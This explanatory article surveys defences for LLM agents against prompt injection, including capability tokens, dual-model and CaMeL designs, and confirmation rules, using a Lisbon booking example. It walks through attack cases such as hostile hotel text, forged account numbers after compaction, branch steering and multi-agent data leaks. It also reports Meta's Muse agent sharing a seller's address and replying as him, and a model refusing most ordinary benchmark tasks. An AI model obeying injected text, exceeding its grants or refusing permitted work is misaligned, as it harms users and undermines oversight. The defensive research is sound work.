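Suppose a banking agent wants to pay a bill. The model proposes the payment and picks a purpose from a fixed list. A policy engine, which contains no language model, then checks seven conditions in order:

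1. The engine has not already confined the agent for suspicious behaviour.
2. The tool is in the catalogue.
3. Protected arguments, such as the recipient, come from an acceptable source.
4. The policy allows the stated purpose for this tool.
5. The agent's trust score is high enough.
6. The agent holds tokens for any steps that must come first, such as checking the balance.
7. The new token would not complete a forbidden combination, such as access to sensitive data together with a way to send it out.

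The model could misstate its purpose, so the fourth condition only limits the agent to purposes that the policy allows.

If all seven hold, the engine issues a cryptographically signed token, so any change to it can be detected. The token names the agent, session, action, resource and purpose. In the sample banking policy, it allows one payment within 30 seconds. A separate gateway forwards the call only after verifying the signature and checking that the token has not expired or been revoked, has calls left, and matches the agent and the requested action.

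Tokens expire or run out of calls, but AgentCap can also revoke them early. Each agent starts with a trust score of 0.8 and loses 30 per cent of its current score after a refused or abnormal call. Three such calls in a row reduce the score to 0.56, 0.39 and 0.27. By default, AgentCap removes the agent's write permissions after the second call, then revokes everything and confines the agent after the third.

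These defaults may be too strict for payments. The sample policy requires a score of at least 0.8 to send money, so a single refusal would block payments until the score recovers. Each normal call closes only 1 per cent of the gap between the current score and 1, so recovery would take 79 normal calls. An attacker who can provoke one refused call could therefore stop a travel assistant from paying for anything during that time.

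Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on two standard sets of simulated attacks, AgentDojo and InjecAgent. AgentDojo has 949 attacked cases and 97 ordinary tasks across banking, travel, Slack and office work. InjecAgent has 1,054 attacked cases. They used two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5.4.

| Test and model | Attack success without AgentCap | Attack success with AgentCap | Fall in ordinary tasks completed |
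|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% | 8.6% | 3.9 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% | 0% | 2.0 points |

With the checks in place, GPT-4o completed three fewer of AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks, and GPT-5.4 completed seven fewer. The checks take less than 0.2 milliseconds.

The zeros come from single runs, and no attacker adapted to the defence. The researchers also wrote the policies by hand while consulting the descriptions of the user tasks, which a company serving real travellers could not do. Some of the attacks that still worked on GPT-4o succeeded because the policy had left an argument unprotected or a source unlabelled. Others aimed only to change what the agent told its user, which no check on tools can prevent.

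### Passing authority to another agent

Many agents divide their work among sub-agents. A travel assistant might have one that reads hotel reviews and another that makes the booking. If both have the same permissions, malicious instructions in a review can get the first sub-agent to use the payment tool.

An agent may delegate no more authority than it received. AgentCap enforces this rule by comparing the parent's token with the child's. The action and resource must be the same. If the parent's token allows *b* calls, expires at time *e* and permits *d* further delegations, the child's values must satisfy *b′* ≤ *b*, *e′* ≤ *e* and *d′* < *d*. Because *d* decreases at every step, a chain of delegation must end.

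In *Authority Is Not a String*, Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026) measured how much separate permissions add. Their system, CapScope, controls agents that repair software. Before the agent opens any file, a language model reads only the user's request and the file names, and predicts which permissions the task will need. Ordinary code checks the prediction and sets it as a limit that hostile text in the files can't raise. Each sub-agent then gets its own smaller set of permissions, so the one that runs tests, for example, can't edit the program.

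The experiment had five repair tasks, five places to put hostile text and four permission schemes, with three trials of each combination. That made 300 runs, all on one small model, Qwen3.5-Flash.

| Permission scheme | Attacks carried out | Repairs completed | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added restrictions | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 s |
| Fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 s |
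| One policy per task, shared by all sub-agents | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 s |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 s |

The list of forbidden actions made almost no difference, because the attacks used ordinary operations that would be legitimate in another task. A policy fitted to the task helped somewhat, but it had to give every sub-agent all the permissions that any of them needed. CapScope did not make the model better at recognising the attacks. The model still proposed the attacker's action in 34 of the 75 runs, and CapScope provided protection by refusing those calls.

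CapScope took more than twice as long as the unrestricted agent, partly because the model often repeated calls that the program had blocked. Two repairs failed because the predicted permissions left out an edit the task needed. All three successful attacks came through an instruction file that the agent loads automatically. Bouras and colleagues attribute the remaining attacks to grants that were too wide, or to hostile text that influenced which permissions a sub-agent received. The agent that grants permissions should therefore read as little untrusted text as possible. In a travel assistant, that agent could work from the user's request alone.

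### Disclosing personal data

In late September 2026, Matt Robb, a consumer technology reviewer in Toronto, let Meta's new personal agent, Muse, handle the sale of a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Sataua reports that, without Robb's knowledge, Muse agreed a sale, gave the buyer his home address and, when the buyer arrived late at night, replied from Robb's account that Robb was there.

*Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a summary of the Guardian's reporting, adds that the buyer had brought his wife and daughter, waited 20 minutes, and thought he was talking to Robb the whole time. If Muse had written under its own name, the buyer would at least have known to ask for Robb himself.

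It is less clear what Robb had authorised. He had entered his address as the pickup location but says he never allowed Muse to share it with buyers. According to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026), Robb said that a standing message setting let Muse arrange the pickup and that he had expected to be asked for further approval. Meta was investigating when Sood (2026) covered the case in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, and it was uncertain whether Muse had exceeded its permissions or used ones it already had.

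Nobody had attacked the agent. If Robb's account is right, one setting covered answering a question, accepting a price and giving out a home address, although these actions have very different consequences. Each disclosure should have its own permission, specifying the data, the recipient and the occasion. For example, Muse might have had permission to send the pickup address to one named buyer after Robb had accepted the price and time.

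Such a permission is hard to enforce if the model already has the address, because it can put the address into any message it may send. CapScope has this gap, and Bouras and colleagues note that a permitted read followed by a permitted write can still move data. A safer design keeps the address out of the model's text by having the model write a placeholder, which the program replaces with the real address only if the grant covers that recipient.

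### Authorisations after compaction

Compacting the agent's history erased Yue's instruction, but compaction can also create permissions that the user never gave. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) studies this in systems such as Progent, in which a language model reads the user's request and writes a list of permitted actions, which ordinary code then enforces.

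The weakness is that Progent takes the latest message marked as the user's to be the user's request. The researchers recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, and each time the program inserted the summary as a user message. Anything in the summary that came from a web page or an email then looked like the user's own words.

In one test, the user gave the agent their landlord's account number and asked what a notice from the landlord said. An attacker had written the notice and put a different account number in it. After compaction, the user asked the agent to pay the rent. The new permissions allowed a payment to the attacker's account in 290 of 320 cases, or 91 per cent. When a newer model wrote the permissions, the figure was still 59 per cent. When the researchers derived the permissions from the user's own messages, it was zero. In 33 of 80 follow-up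 sessions, an agent working under the faulty permissions sent the money to the attacker.

A better summariser would not solve this. The ones in the study usually flagged hostile instructions, but a false account number looks just like a real one. Fei and colleagues prove a limit for any system that decides from text alone. Let *p*<sub>L</sub> be the probability that the system accepts a value from a legitimate record, and *p*<sub>A</sub> the probability that it accepts one from an attacker's forgery. Then

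*p*<sub>L</sub> − *p*<sub>A</sub> ≤ TV(*P*<sub>L</sub>, *P*<sub>A</sub>),

where *P*<sub>L</sub> and *P*<sub>A</sub> are the probability distributions of the text in the two cases. TV is the total variation distance between them, which runs from 0, when the two are identical, to 1, when it is always possible to tell them apart. For a perfect forgery the distance is 0, so the system has to accept the forgery as often as the real record.

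To fix this, the researchers give the agent and the permission system different inputs. The agent reads the summary, while the permission system reads only the user's messages, which the program marks with a cryptographic code on arrival and copies unchanged across each compaction. If a message is missing, altered or out of order, the system permits nothing. In 40 attacked sessions, no attack succeeded while the agent worked from a summary.

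OpenAI has made a simpler change to Codex. Since 15 October 2026, the component that reviews risky actions has treated summaries as the assistant's words. Before the change, it approved 5 of 33 attacks that relied on a doctored summary, and afterwards it approved none.

Neither change helps if the user tells the agent to pay whatever account the notice gives. In that case, the program has to authenticate the notice, for example by checking a digital signature.

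Another option is to fix the permissions at the first request and never rewrite them. In the researchers' tests, agents with fixed permissions completed a second, unrelated task in only 7 of 60 sessions, compared with 41 when each request got new permissions. But a trip is one task, so a travel assistant can fix its permissions at the start and ask the user for any others it needs.

### Predicting what a user would allow

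Someone has to set the agent's limits, but few users want to write a policy before they book a hotel. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) examined five commercial agents and found that they tended either to interrupt the user often or to let a second model decide, with little explanation or control for the user.

A program might instead learn to predict which permissions each user would grant. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) had about 200 people in the United States decide which data an imaginary assistant could share in tasks such as travel, shopping and banking. The researchers then predicted each person's answers from their earlier choices, their background and the choices of similar people.

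The predictions were right 85.1 per cent of the time, but a program that always allowed access would have scored 69 per cent, because people had allowed it in 5,244 of the 7,563 decisions. With no record of the user's earlier choices, the model scored 66.9 per cent, slightly worse than always allowing access. The test also left out all answers of "yes, but ask me next time" or "no, but ask me next time", which were more than half of the total, so the score covers only the cases in which people had a settled preference.

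The model's errors matter more than its average accuracy. When people wanted to withhold data, the model shared it 15.2 per cent of the time. At that rate, a traveller with ten items to keep private could expect one or two to be shared. When the model answered only the requests it was most confident about, its accuracy rose to 94.4 per cent, but it covered only 25.9 per cent of requests and left the rest to the user.

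People's own choices are also a poor guide to what data an agent needs. When participants wrongly believed that the assistant needed a piece of data, they shared it 78 per cent of the time, and a model that learns from these choices will learn to overshare. Passport documents and travel itineraries were among the items people disagreed about most, so predictions are least useful for some of the data a travel assistant handles. An agent could reasonably use a prediction to fill in a seat preference, but it should never release a passport number on the basis of one.

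Letting users set general rules in advance has problems too. Yan compared three designs with 113 people who had no software background. Each person supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which were overreach. One group first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. That group blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than people who approved each action separately. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and they approved most of the overreach that went through when the agent asked. A company should therefore set tight limits for each kind of task rather than expect its users to write them.

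### A permission table for a €900 trip

Suppose a user in Dublin asks for a trip to a conference in Lisbon from 10 to 12 March, with a total budget of €900 and no more than €180 a night for the hotel. Three nights cost at most €540, which leaves €360 for the return flight. The program shows this split to the user and creates the grants below as each step begins.

| Step | What the agent may do | Limits | Data it may disclose | When the grant ends |
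|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check the dates | Read the calendar | This user's entries for 9 to 12 March | None | After one read or 5 minutes |
| Compare flights | Search | Dublin to Lisbon on 9 March, returning 12 March; up to €360 | Route and dates | When the user picks a flight, or after 1 hour |
| Compare hotels | Search and read reviews | Lisbon, three nights, up to €180 a night | City, dates, one guest | When the user picks a hotel, or after 1 hour |
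| Book the flight | Make one booking and one payment | The flight the user picked, at the price shown, up to €360 | Name, date of birth and contact details, to the airline | After payment or 15 minutes |
| Supply the passport number | Ask the program to fill it in; the model never sees it | Only if the airline requires it for this booking | Passport number, to the airline | After one use or 15 minutes |
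| Book the hotel | Make one booking and one payment | The hotel the user picked, at the price shown, up to €540; comments field left empty | Name and contact details, to the hotel | After payment or 15 minutes |
| Save the trip | Create two calendar entries | Travel dates only, with no invitees | None | After two entries or 5 minutes |
| Anything else, such as sending email or cancelling a booking | Nothing | Needs a new grant from the user | None | Not applicable |

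The prices include taxes and fees, so the limit applies to the full cost of a cheap room with a large charge at checkout. The program also keeps a running total for the whole trip. ScopeGate's ceiling applies to each payment separately, and AgentCap's budget counts calls, so neither would detect several permitted payments adding up to more than €900.

These limits stop several of the attacks on the threat map. A hotel description cannot get the agent to book a €400 suite or copy personal data into the comments field. A malicious calendar invitation cannot expose the user's appointments in other weeks, because the agent never reads them. If one sub-agent searches and another books, the searching one reads the reviews but never holds a payment grant. But dishonest reviews could still lead the agent to book a poor hotel at €175 a night, which is within every limit.

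The limits will sometimes block a trip the user would have accepted. If the cheapest flight costs €380, the agent must stop, even if a hotel at €150 a night would keep the total within budget. The agent can propose moving €20 from the hotel to the flight, but only the user can approve the change. If the user does, the program issues a new flight grant for €380 and lowers the hotel's limit to €520.

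## Keeping untrusted text from choosing the agent's actions

In the Lisbon example the user picks the hotel, so a hostile hotel description can't by itself make the agent spend money. But many people will want the assistant to pick the hotel too, and then the text on a hotel's own page could determine how the agent uses a valid permission to book.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must have no way to trigger a consequential action. At a minimum, the agent must then have no tool that could damage the system or leak data. Its output needs limits as well, because a link in a reply can carry private information to whoever runs the linked site, and a misleading sentence in a saved note can affect the agent's next task.

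The rule covers all untrusted text, whether or not it looks malicious. Siu, He and colleagues (2026) give a good reason in *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework*. One of them reviewed all 45 attack goals in two benchmarks, AgentDojo and WASP, and for each found an ordinary situation in which a user would want the same action. Emailing someone's passport and bank details to an outside address is theft if a web page asked for it, but it may be part of a visa application if the user did. Whether the action is an attack depends on who asked for it, which the wording of the request can't establish.

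### Six patterns for separating reading from acting

All six patterns put something between a stranger's text and the choice of action, and they differ in how much they let through.

With an action selector, the model picks from a list of ready-made actions and never receives the results, so untrusted text in those results can't reach it. A customer-service bot of this kind can send someone a link to their last order or to the password settings. A travel assistant could open a search page for Lisbon hotels but couldn't compare them, because it would have to read the page.

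In plan-then-execute, the model commits to a list of actions before it receives any results. Hostile text in those results can't add a step, but it can still affect what goes into the existing steps. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an assistant that tidies a user's files and has committed to using only two commands, one to find files and one to move them. A hostile file could still cause it to move private documents to a public network drive.

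In the map-reduce pattern, named after a method of distributed computing, a separate copy of the model reads each document alone, and a later step combines the answers. In the paper's example, a shopping tool summarises product reviews. Each copy reads one review and fills in fixed categories such as "good price" or "easy to use", and the tool then adds up the results. A hostile review can get its own product marked with every category, as an ordinary fake review could, but it can't affect how the tool reads any other review.

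In context minimisation, the program deletes the user's own message once the model has turned it into something narrower, such as a database query. If a customer hides a demand for a huge discount in a request for a car quote, the model that writes the answer never receives the demand.

The paper recommends the remaining two patterns for booking. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting the agent into two models. A planning model receives the user's request and can call tools, but never receives untrusted text. A reading model processes the untrusted text and has no tools. The reading model may well follow a hostile instruction, but it can then only give a wrong answer.

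The program must pass that answer to the rest of the agent without passing on the instruction. It can restrict the answer to a harmless form, such as a number or a yes or no. It can also store the answer in a named variable, such as `$ADDRESS`, that the planning model can refer to but not read, like the home-address placeholder in the previous section.

In code-then-execute, the planning model writes a complete program before the agent reads anything from outside. The program can call tools and pass text to reading models. It can contain loops and conditions, which makes it more flexible than a list of steps. For example, a user might want the cheapest hotel with free cancellation, or the cheapest overall if none offers it. The planning model can write code for both cases before the search shows which one applies.

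### Five designs for a booking assistant

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply these ideas to the booking assistant whose threats appear earlier, where both the user and the hotels may be hostile. They go through five designs:

1. An unconstrained agent receives the request, the calendar and the hotels' pages directly. It can change any calendar event and send any request to a provider, and only its written instructions limit it to booking. This design is the most flexible, and every kind of injection can work against it.
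2. A topic classifier screens the user's message and rejects anything unrelated to booking. It will refuse some honest requests. It also gives a single verdict on the whole message, so a user can attach an improper question to a real booking, and it does nothing about hostile text from hotels.
3. The agent gets exactly the calendar access of the person it serves. This costs no usefulness, and a malicious user can no longer read or change a colleague's calendar. Hostile text in invitations and on hotel pages still works.
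4. The calendar tool returns free time slots without the descriptions of events. That closes one route for strangers but leaves the hotels' pages. The assistant also loses any useful details in the descriptions, such as the address of a conference.
5. The agent uses the dual-model or code pattern. It fixes its plan from the user's request alone, and a model without tools judges how suitable each hotel is. Hotels can no longer add actions, but they can still influence the judgement.

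A real product would combine several of these patterns, as the paper recommends in general, because no single one is likely to cover every threat. For instance, matching the agent's access to the user's protects against a malicious user, which the fixed plan can't do because that user wrote the request the plan comes from.

### One hotel search, with and without the separation

Suppose the user asks the assistant to choose and book a quiet hotel near the conference centre in Lisbon for three nights from 9 March, at up to €180 a night. The search finds three hotels. Hotel B's description contains an instruction to book its suite at €400 a night.

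A naive agent runs the ordinary loop, without the permission checks from the previous section:

```
text = operator_rules + user_request
repeat:
    output = model(text)
    if output is a tool call:
        text = text + run(output)
    else:
        show output to the user and stop
```

On the first pass, the model receives the rules and the request and calls the hotel search. The program adds all three descriptions to the text, so on the second pass the model receives the user's request and Hotel B's instruction in one sequence. If it follows the instruction, `run` books the suite for €1,200, because the program can't determine which part of the text led to the call.

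In the dual-model agent, the planning model instead writes this program before the search takes place:

```
hotels = search_hotels("Lisbon", arrive="9 March", nights=3, max_price=180)
for h in hotels:
    h.score = reading_model(
        question = "How quiet and how close to the conference centre?",
        text     = h.description,
        answer   = whole_number(0, 10))
best = the hotel with the highest score
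book_room(best.id, room="standard", price=best.price)
```

The hostile instruction now reaches only one component:

| Component | What it receives | What Hotel B's instruction can do there |
|---|---|---|
| Planning model | The request and the list of tools | Nothing, because it never arrives |
| Reading model, for Hotels A and C | The question and that hotel's description | Nothing, because each call is separate |
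| Reading model, for Hotel B | The question and Hotel B's description | Raise Hotel B's score to 10 |
| Surrounding program | The scores, prices and identifiers | Make Hotel B the winner |
| Booking tool | One identifier, "standard" and the price | Nothing more |

At worst, the agent books a standard room at Hotel B for at most €540. The room may be noisy, but the agent won't book a suite or send data anywhere not specified in the plan.

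The same rigidity makes the dual-model agent less adaptable. If the search finds nothing under €180, the naive agent can try the next district or ask the user for more money, but the dual-model agent can do so only if the planning model included that case in advance.

The program's safety also depends on the answer being a number. If the reading model instead returned a short summary to show the user, text from Hotel B, including a link, could end up in it. The program should then display the summary as plain text, labelled as coming from the hotel.

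### CaMeL and its rules on data flow

The dual-model pattern controls which tools run, but not the data passed to them. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains this gap in his earlier design. A user asks the assistant to send Bob a document he requested, and says Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The planning model writes a correct plan, and the reading model extracts the address. Anyone who can edit the notes can replace Bob's address with their own, and the agent then sends them the document while still following the plan.

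*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives computer-checked proofs that an injection cannot add a tool call to a dual-model agent. But in an example without further protection, the reading model copies private notes into a reply, which the agent then sends as planned.

CaMeL, short for Capabilities for Machine Learning, is Google DeepMind's answer and the fullest version of the code pattern. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* introduced it in 2025. It works as follows:

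1. The planning model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python.
2. A special interpreter runs the program and attaches tags to every value. The tags record where the value came from and who may read it.
3. When the program computes one value from another, the new value keeps the old one's tags.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short piece of ordinary code that allows or blocks the call according to the tags.

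*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal study of such systems, works through an email example. The planning model writes the subject and body, so an injection can't change them. The reading model extracts the recipient's address from an email, so the address stays untrusted wherever the program passes it. In the version Willison describes, a policy would allow the email to go to an address the user already trusts and ask the user about any other. A product could use both CaMeL's tags, which describe data, and the capability tokens of the previous section, which authorise actions.

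For the Lisbon trip, a policy could allow text in a hotel's comments field only if it came from the user's own message. This is more flexible than always leaving the field empty.

The choice of hotel is harder to control because Hotel B's description affects the booking indirectly, through a comparison of scores. A policy against all such influence would block every booking that depended on reading about hotels, so the designer has to permit some of it. Indirect influence is also difficult to track. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, acknowledge a finding from *The LLMbda Calculus* that CaMeL's interpreter misses some indirect dependencies and may leave an untrusted value marked as trusted.

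*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* proves that an attacker who sees the contents of a blocked request can learn about the private notes, but that revealing only the blocked tool's name is harmless. Error messages that leave the agent should therefore contain only the tool's name.

CaMeL also helps protect privacy. The planning model needs to be capable, so it will often run on an AI company's servers, but it receives only the user's request. A smaller model can read the private emails on the user's own device.

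*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* acknowledges that prompt injection is not fully solved, because someone has to write and maintain the policies and users may tire of approving exceptions. Willison shares the worry because, after two decades of working on application security, he still hasn't fully figured out Amazon's permissions system.

### The cost in completed tasks

Other researchers who tested CaMeL agree that it stops nearly all the attacks in standard benchmarks, but they also found that it leaves many ordinary tasks unfinished.

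Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on five models with a version of AgentDojo for teams of agents, using 949 attacked cases per model. Average attack success fell from 12.9 per cent to 0.2 per cent. On a separate set of 112 industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the reduction was 13.4 points.

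*SecureClaw* (2026) reports less favourable results for CaMeL. None of 629 attacks succeeded against it, but it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary AgentDojo tasks. Progent and SecureClaw, a rival defence that keeps the ordinary agent loop, each completed 59. SecureClaw's own developers ran the comparison, and they had to adapt CaMeL's published code to do so.

Part of the difference between these results probably comes from the models. *MetaPermit* (2026) examined CaMeL running on the model MiniMax-M2.7, which usually wrote a program that fetched the necessary information and then stopped before doing what the user wanted. An agent that never reaches the payment step can't make a wrong payment, so a low attack success rate means little without the number of tasks completed.

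Most of the failures that Peters-Gill and colleagues examined had a more basic cause. The need for another step became clear only after a tool had returned its result, and CaMeL, unlike an ordinary agent, cannot add a step at that point because it can follow only the paths already in its program.

In other cases, a sub-agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for something close instead. The program had no check for this and carried on. A travel assistant could book the wrong night in the same way, even without an attacker.

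The planning model also has to write the code that handles each tool's output before it receives any, so the researchers had to add a full description of the output format to every tool. A company with twenty tools can do this with modest effort, but nobody can do it for the whole web.

### Later designs for browsers and teams of agents

Many hotels and airlines offer agents no direct connection, so a travel assistant often has to use their websites. CaMeL is harder to apply to websites because its policies rely on tools with a clear meaning, such as "send an email", whereas a click might book a room, post a reply or change a password, depending on the page.

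*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) keeps the fixed plan but makes it much larger. A planning model tries to predict every situation the agent could meet on screen and writes a branch for each, such as what to do if a cookie notice appears. A reading model looks at the screen and reports which situation applies. An average plan has about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 tool calls and 4 branches for AgentDojo tasks.

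With Claude Sonnet 4.5 operating the screen, the system completed 57 per cent of the tasks that the same model could do without the defence, counting a task as completed if any of five attempts succeeded. On the first attempt alone, the figure was 28 per cent.

Foerster and colleagues also describe branch steering, an attack that such plans still allow. An attacker misleads the reading model so that the agent takes a branch that is in the plan but wrong for the situation. In their test, the reading model mistook an advertisement for a cookie notice, and the agent clicked it and went to the attacker's website. The plan permitted the click because dealing with cookie notices was part of the task. Two further checks, one of the page's code and one by a second model, could not reliably stop such attacks.

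In *Prismata* (Villa, Tan and colleagues, 2026), the agent still chooses each step after looking at the page, but a separate program first removes from the page whatever the task doesn't need.

A web page is structured as a tree, in which sections contain boxes and boxes contain text and buttons. For each button, Prismata gives a language model the user's task and only the branch that leads from the top of the page to that button. The model then judges whether the task needs the button. A hostile review outside that branch can't affect the judgement.

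When a stranger's text does lie on the branch, a label such as "Reviews" usually comes before it. Prismata reads down the branch one level at a time, and when it reaches such a label, it marks everything below as untrusted without reading further. Ordinary code then deletes any untrusted text the task doesn't need and makes the rest read-only. Villa and colleagues checked 90,408 pieces of untrusted content from real websites and found that only 94, or 0.1 per cent, lay on the way to a button or link and had no label before them.

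In tests with three kinds of deceptive pop-up, Prismata reduced attack success from 85.5 to 0.7 per cent. Ordinary task completion fell by about a ninth, from 29.9 to 26.6 per cent. This loss is much smaller than CaMeL's, but the agent failed most tasks with or without the defence. The main tests also covered only pop-ups, which are easier to remove than a hostile sentence in a review the agent needs to read.

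Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, move the check earlier. Their agent writes its actions as code in the Scala programming language, and the compiler rejects unsafe code before it runs. Private data arrives in a sealed container, and the compiler accepts only operations on the contents that cannot write a file, use the network or affect anything else. The researchers report no significant loss in task performance. They note that hostile text can still influence the agent, and that their system only prevents the agent from acting beyond its capabilities.

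#### When one agent instructs another

Fixed plans can fail in a team of agents, even if every agent has one. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team of three agents that all used CaMeL. One read a database of job applicants, another sent messages, and the third coordinated them. The user wanted a summary sent to a colleague, and the database contained a hostile instruction. The coordinator put the summary into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. The messaging agent then planned an extra email that sent the applicants' data to the attacker.

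Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, uses two separate channels between agents. One carries instructions and can't contain anything derived from a tool's output. The other carries data that the receiving agent's planning model can't read. In their tests, this reduced attack success from 0.2 per cent to zero but lowered task completion by a further 3.2 points on average.

A travel assistant whose search agent passes results to a booking agent needs the same separation. The search agent should pass an identifier and a price as data, and the instruction to book should come from the original plan.

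### What hostile text can still change

In every design that reads hotel descriptions, a hostile hotel can still try to improve its ranking or supply a false value for a step the plan permits. Villa and colleagues therefore leave fake reviews out of their threat model, regarding them as a problem for the sites that host reviews that existed long before AI agents.

Ordinary code can limit untrusted text's influence on an agent's actions, and it works best when the user has named exactly what they want. Hossen (2026), in *The Agent Clicks Approve*, tested browser agents logged in to their user's account. In all 73 undefended attack runs, a short note on a web page led the agent either to give an outsider access to the account or to register an outside address to receive its billing data. On one of the models, 7 of 10 attacks still succeeded when a written instruction said that only the user's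 task could authorise such access.

Hossen then had the service compare each request with the account, application or address named in the user's task. The agents still sent the unauthorised request in all 70 attack runs, and the service rejected it every time. All 73 legitimate requests went through.

Such an exact comparison is impossible when the user leaves the choice to the agent. A request for "a quiet hotel" names no hotel, so code can only limit how far the choice can go wrong. For the Lisbon search, it could:

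- confirm that the dates, number of guests, price and cancellation terms match the request immediately before booking;
- calculate the distance to the conference centre from the booking site's map data, so that the reading model doesn't have to judge it from the description;
- take the address for any message from the user's contacts or the booking site's records, and never from a hotel's text;
- limit how much the reading model's score can count.

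Suppose a travel-booking assistant ranks hotels by 0.8*g* + 0.2*r*, where *g* is a hotel's average guest rating and *r* is the reading model's score, both from 0 to 10. A hostile description controls only *r*, so it can add at most 2 points. If Hotel A has a guest rating of 8.6 and an honest score of 7, its total is 8.28. Hotel B, with a guest rating of 6.5, would rank below it even with a score of 10, which would bring its total to 7.2. With a guest rating of 8.0, Hotel B could reach 8.4 and rank first, but the user would still get a hotel that most guests liked.

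Guest ratings can also be false. If a hotel has *n* ratings, one false rating can move the average by at most 10/*n* points, or 0.25 for a hotel with 40. A hotel that buys hundreds of false ratings can still get past this check, just as it can mislead human customers.

### The case for flexible agents

*Learning to Inject* (2026) objects that designs which plan first sacrifice the flexibility that makes agents useful. It argues for defences that suit the agents people actually use, which read untrusted text and reason about what to do next. The completion rates above partly support this objection, since people are unlikely to keep an assistant that finishes 29 of 97 tasks.

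People also tend to give agents vague instructions. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, sorted tasks by how much the user had specified. Attacks succeeded much more often when the user left the choice of action to the content, as in a request to do whatever the organiser asks in an email. Fixed plans also work worst on these tasks. The two problems are connected because completing such a task means letting the email determine the action, so no design can both complete the task and prevent that.

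Another argument for flexible agents is that the newest models may not need such strict designs, but GPT-5.5's perfect score on one benchmark is weak evidence that it can resist new attacks. In the tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, none of the 949 attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5, even with no added defence. However, those attacks were fixed in advance, and Ma and colleagues found that fixed attacks often make a defence look much better than it is. GPT-5.5 was also one of the two models in Hossen's experiment, where every attack succeeded when no defence was in place.

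A more cautious model can be less useful. Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 ordinary tasks in the same benchmark, perhaps because they resembled a security test.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues respond to the demand for flexibility by recommending agents built for one application at a time, where the designer knows which steps a task can need, rather than general agents. For an email and calendar assistant, they think it very unlikely that untrusted text should ever determine which actions the agent takes. Results from Foerster and colleagues partly support this, because many computer tasks that seemed to need constant improvisation were predictable enough to plan. The loss in performance should also shrink as planning models improve, though a loss of 13.4 points with two of the strongest models of 2026 is still large.

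The reply is convincing for travel booking. Searching for ideas needs flexibility, but paying for a room takes the same few steps every time. A company can let a flexible agent browse with only the city and dates, without an account, payment tool or personal data, and then have a fixed program make the booking. Hostile text could waste the browsing agent's time or spoil its suggestions, but the agent would have no valuable data to leak and no money to spend.

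The reply is weaker for the SOC agent. An analyst investigating an alert chooses what to look at next based on the last log, and an intruder may have written part of that log. A fixed plan would stop the intruder from steering the investigation, but it would also stop the agent from following an unexpected lead. The separation can still apply at the end of the process, so that the agent investigates freely with read-only tools but cannot directly isolate a computer or close an alert.

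## Deciding when a person must confirm

Even with limits on permissions and untrusted text, a task may require actions that a stranger may have influenced, such as paying for the hotel a reading model ranked first. The usual last check is a confirmation, in which a person approves a specific action before the program carries it out. Wang, Li and Tian found this kind of check in 15 of the 21 production agents they examined (*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, 2026).

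The more often an agent asks people to confirm its actions, the less attention they pay to each request, so unnecessary requests make the necessary ones less effective. The designer therefore has to decide which few actions need confirmation.

### Run, ask or never

Three properties of an action matter most:

- Impact is how much money, data or working time someone could lose if the action is wrong.
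- Reversibility is whether the user can undo the action fully, cheaply and before it does harm.
- Effect on others is whether the action reaches anyone besides the user, such as the recipient of a message or the people who rely on a server.

The program can then apply this rule, in order:

1. Never carry out an action that the task doesn't need, or one whose possible damage is too great to approve on a small screen in the middle of a task.
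2. Run an action without asking if its impact is small, the user can undo it and it affects nobody else.
3. Ask about everything else.

| Action | Impact | Can the user undo it? | Affects others? | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for hotels by city and date | Small | Nothing to undo | No | Run |
| Add a trip to the calendar, with no invitees | Small | Yes | No | Run |
| Pay for a room | Large | Only until the cancellation deadline | Yes | Ask |
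| Email an itinerary to a colleague | Depends on the contents | No | Yes | Ask |
| Isolate an employee's laptop | Moderate | Yes, but not the lost working time | Yes | Ask |
| Permanently delete old email | Large | No | Possibly | Never |
| Send a passport number to anyone but the airline | Large | No | Yes | Never |

The rule applies to both an action and its values, so one tool can fall under all three headings. With an email tool, an agent might send the user a reminder without asking, ask before writing to a colleague, and never write to a mailing list.

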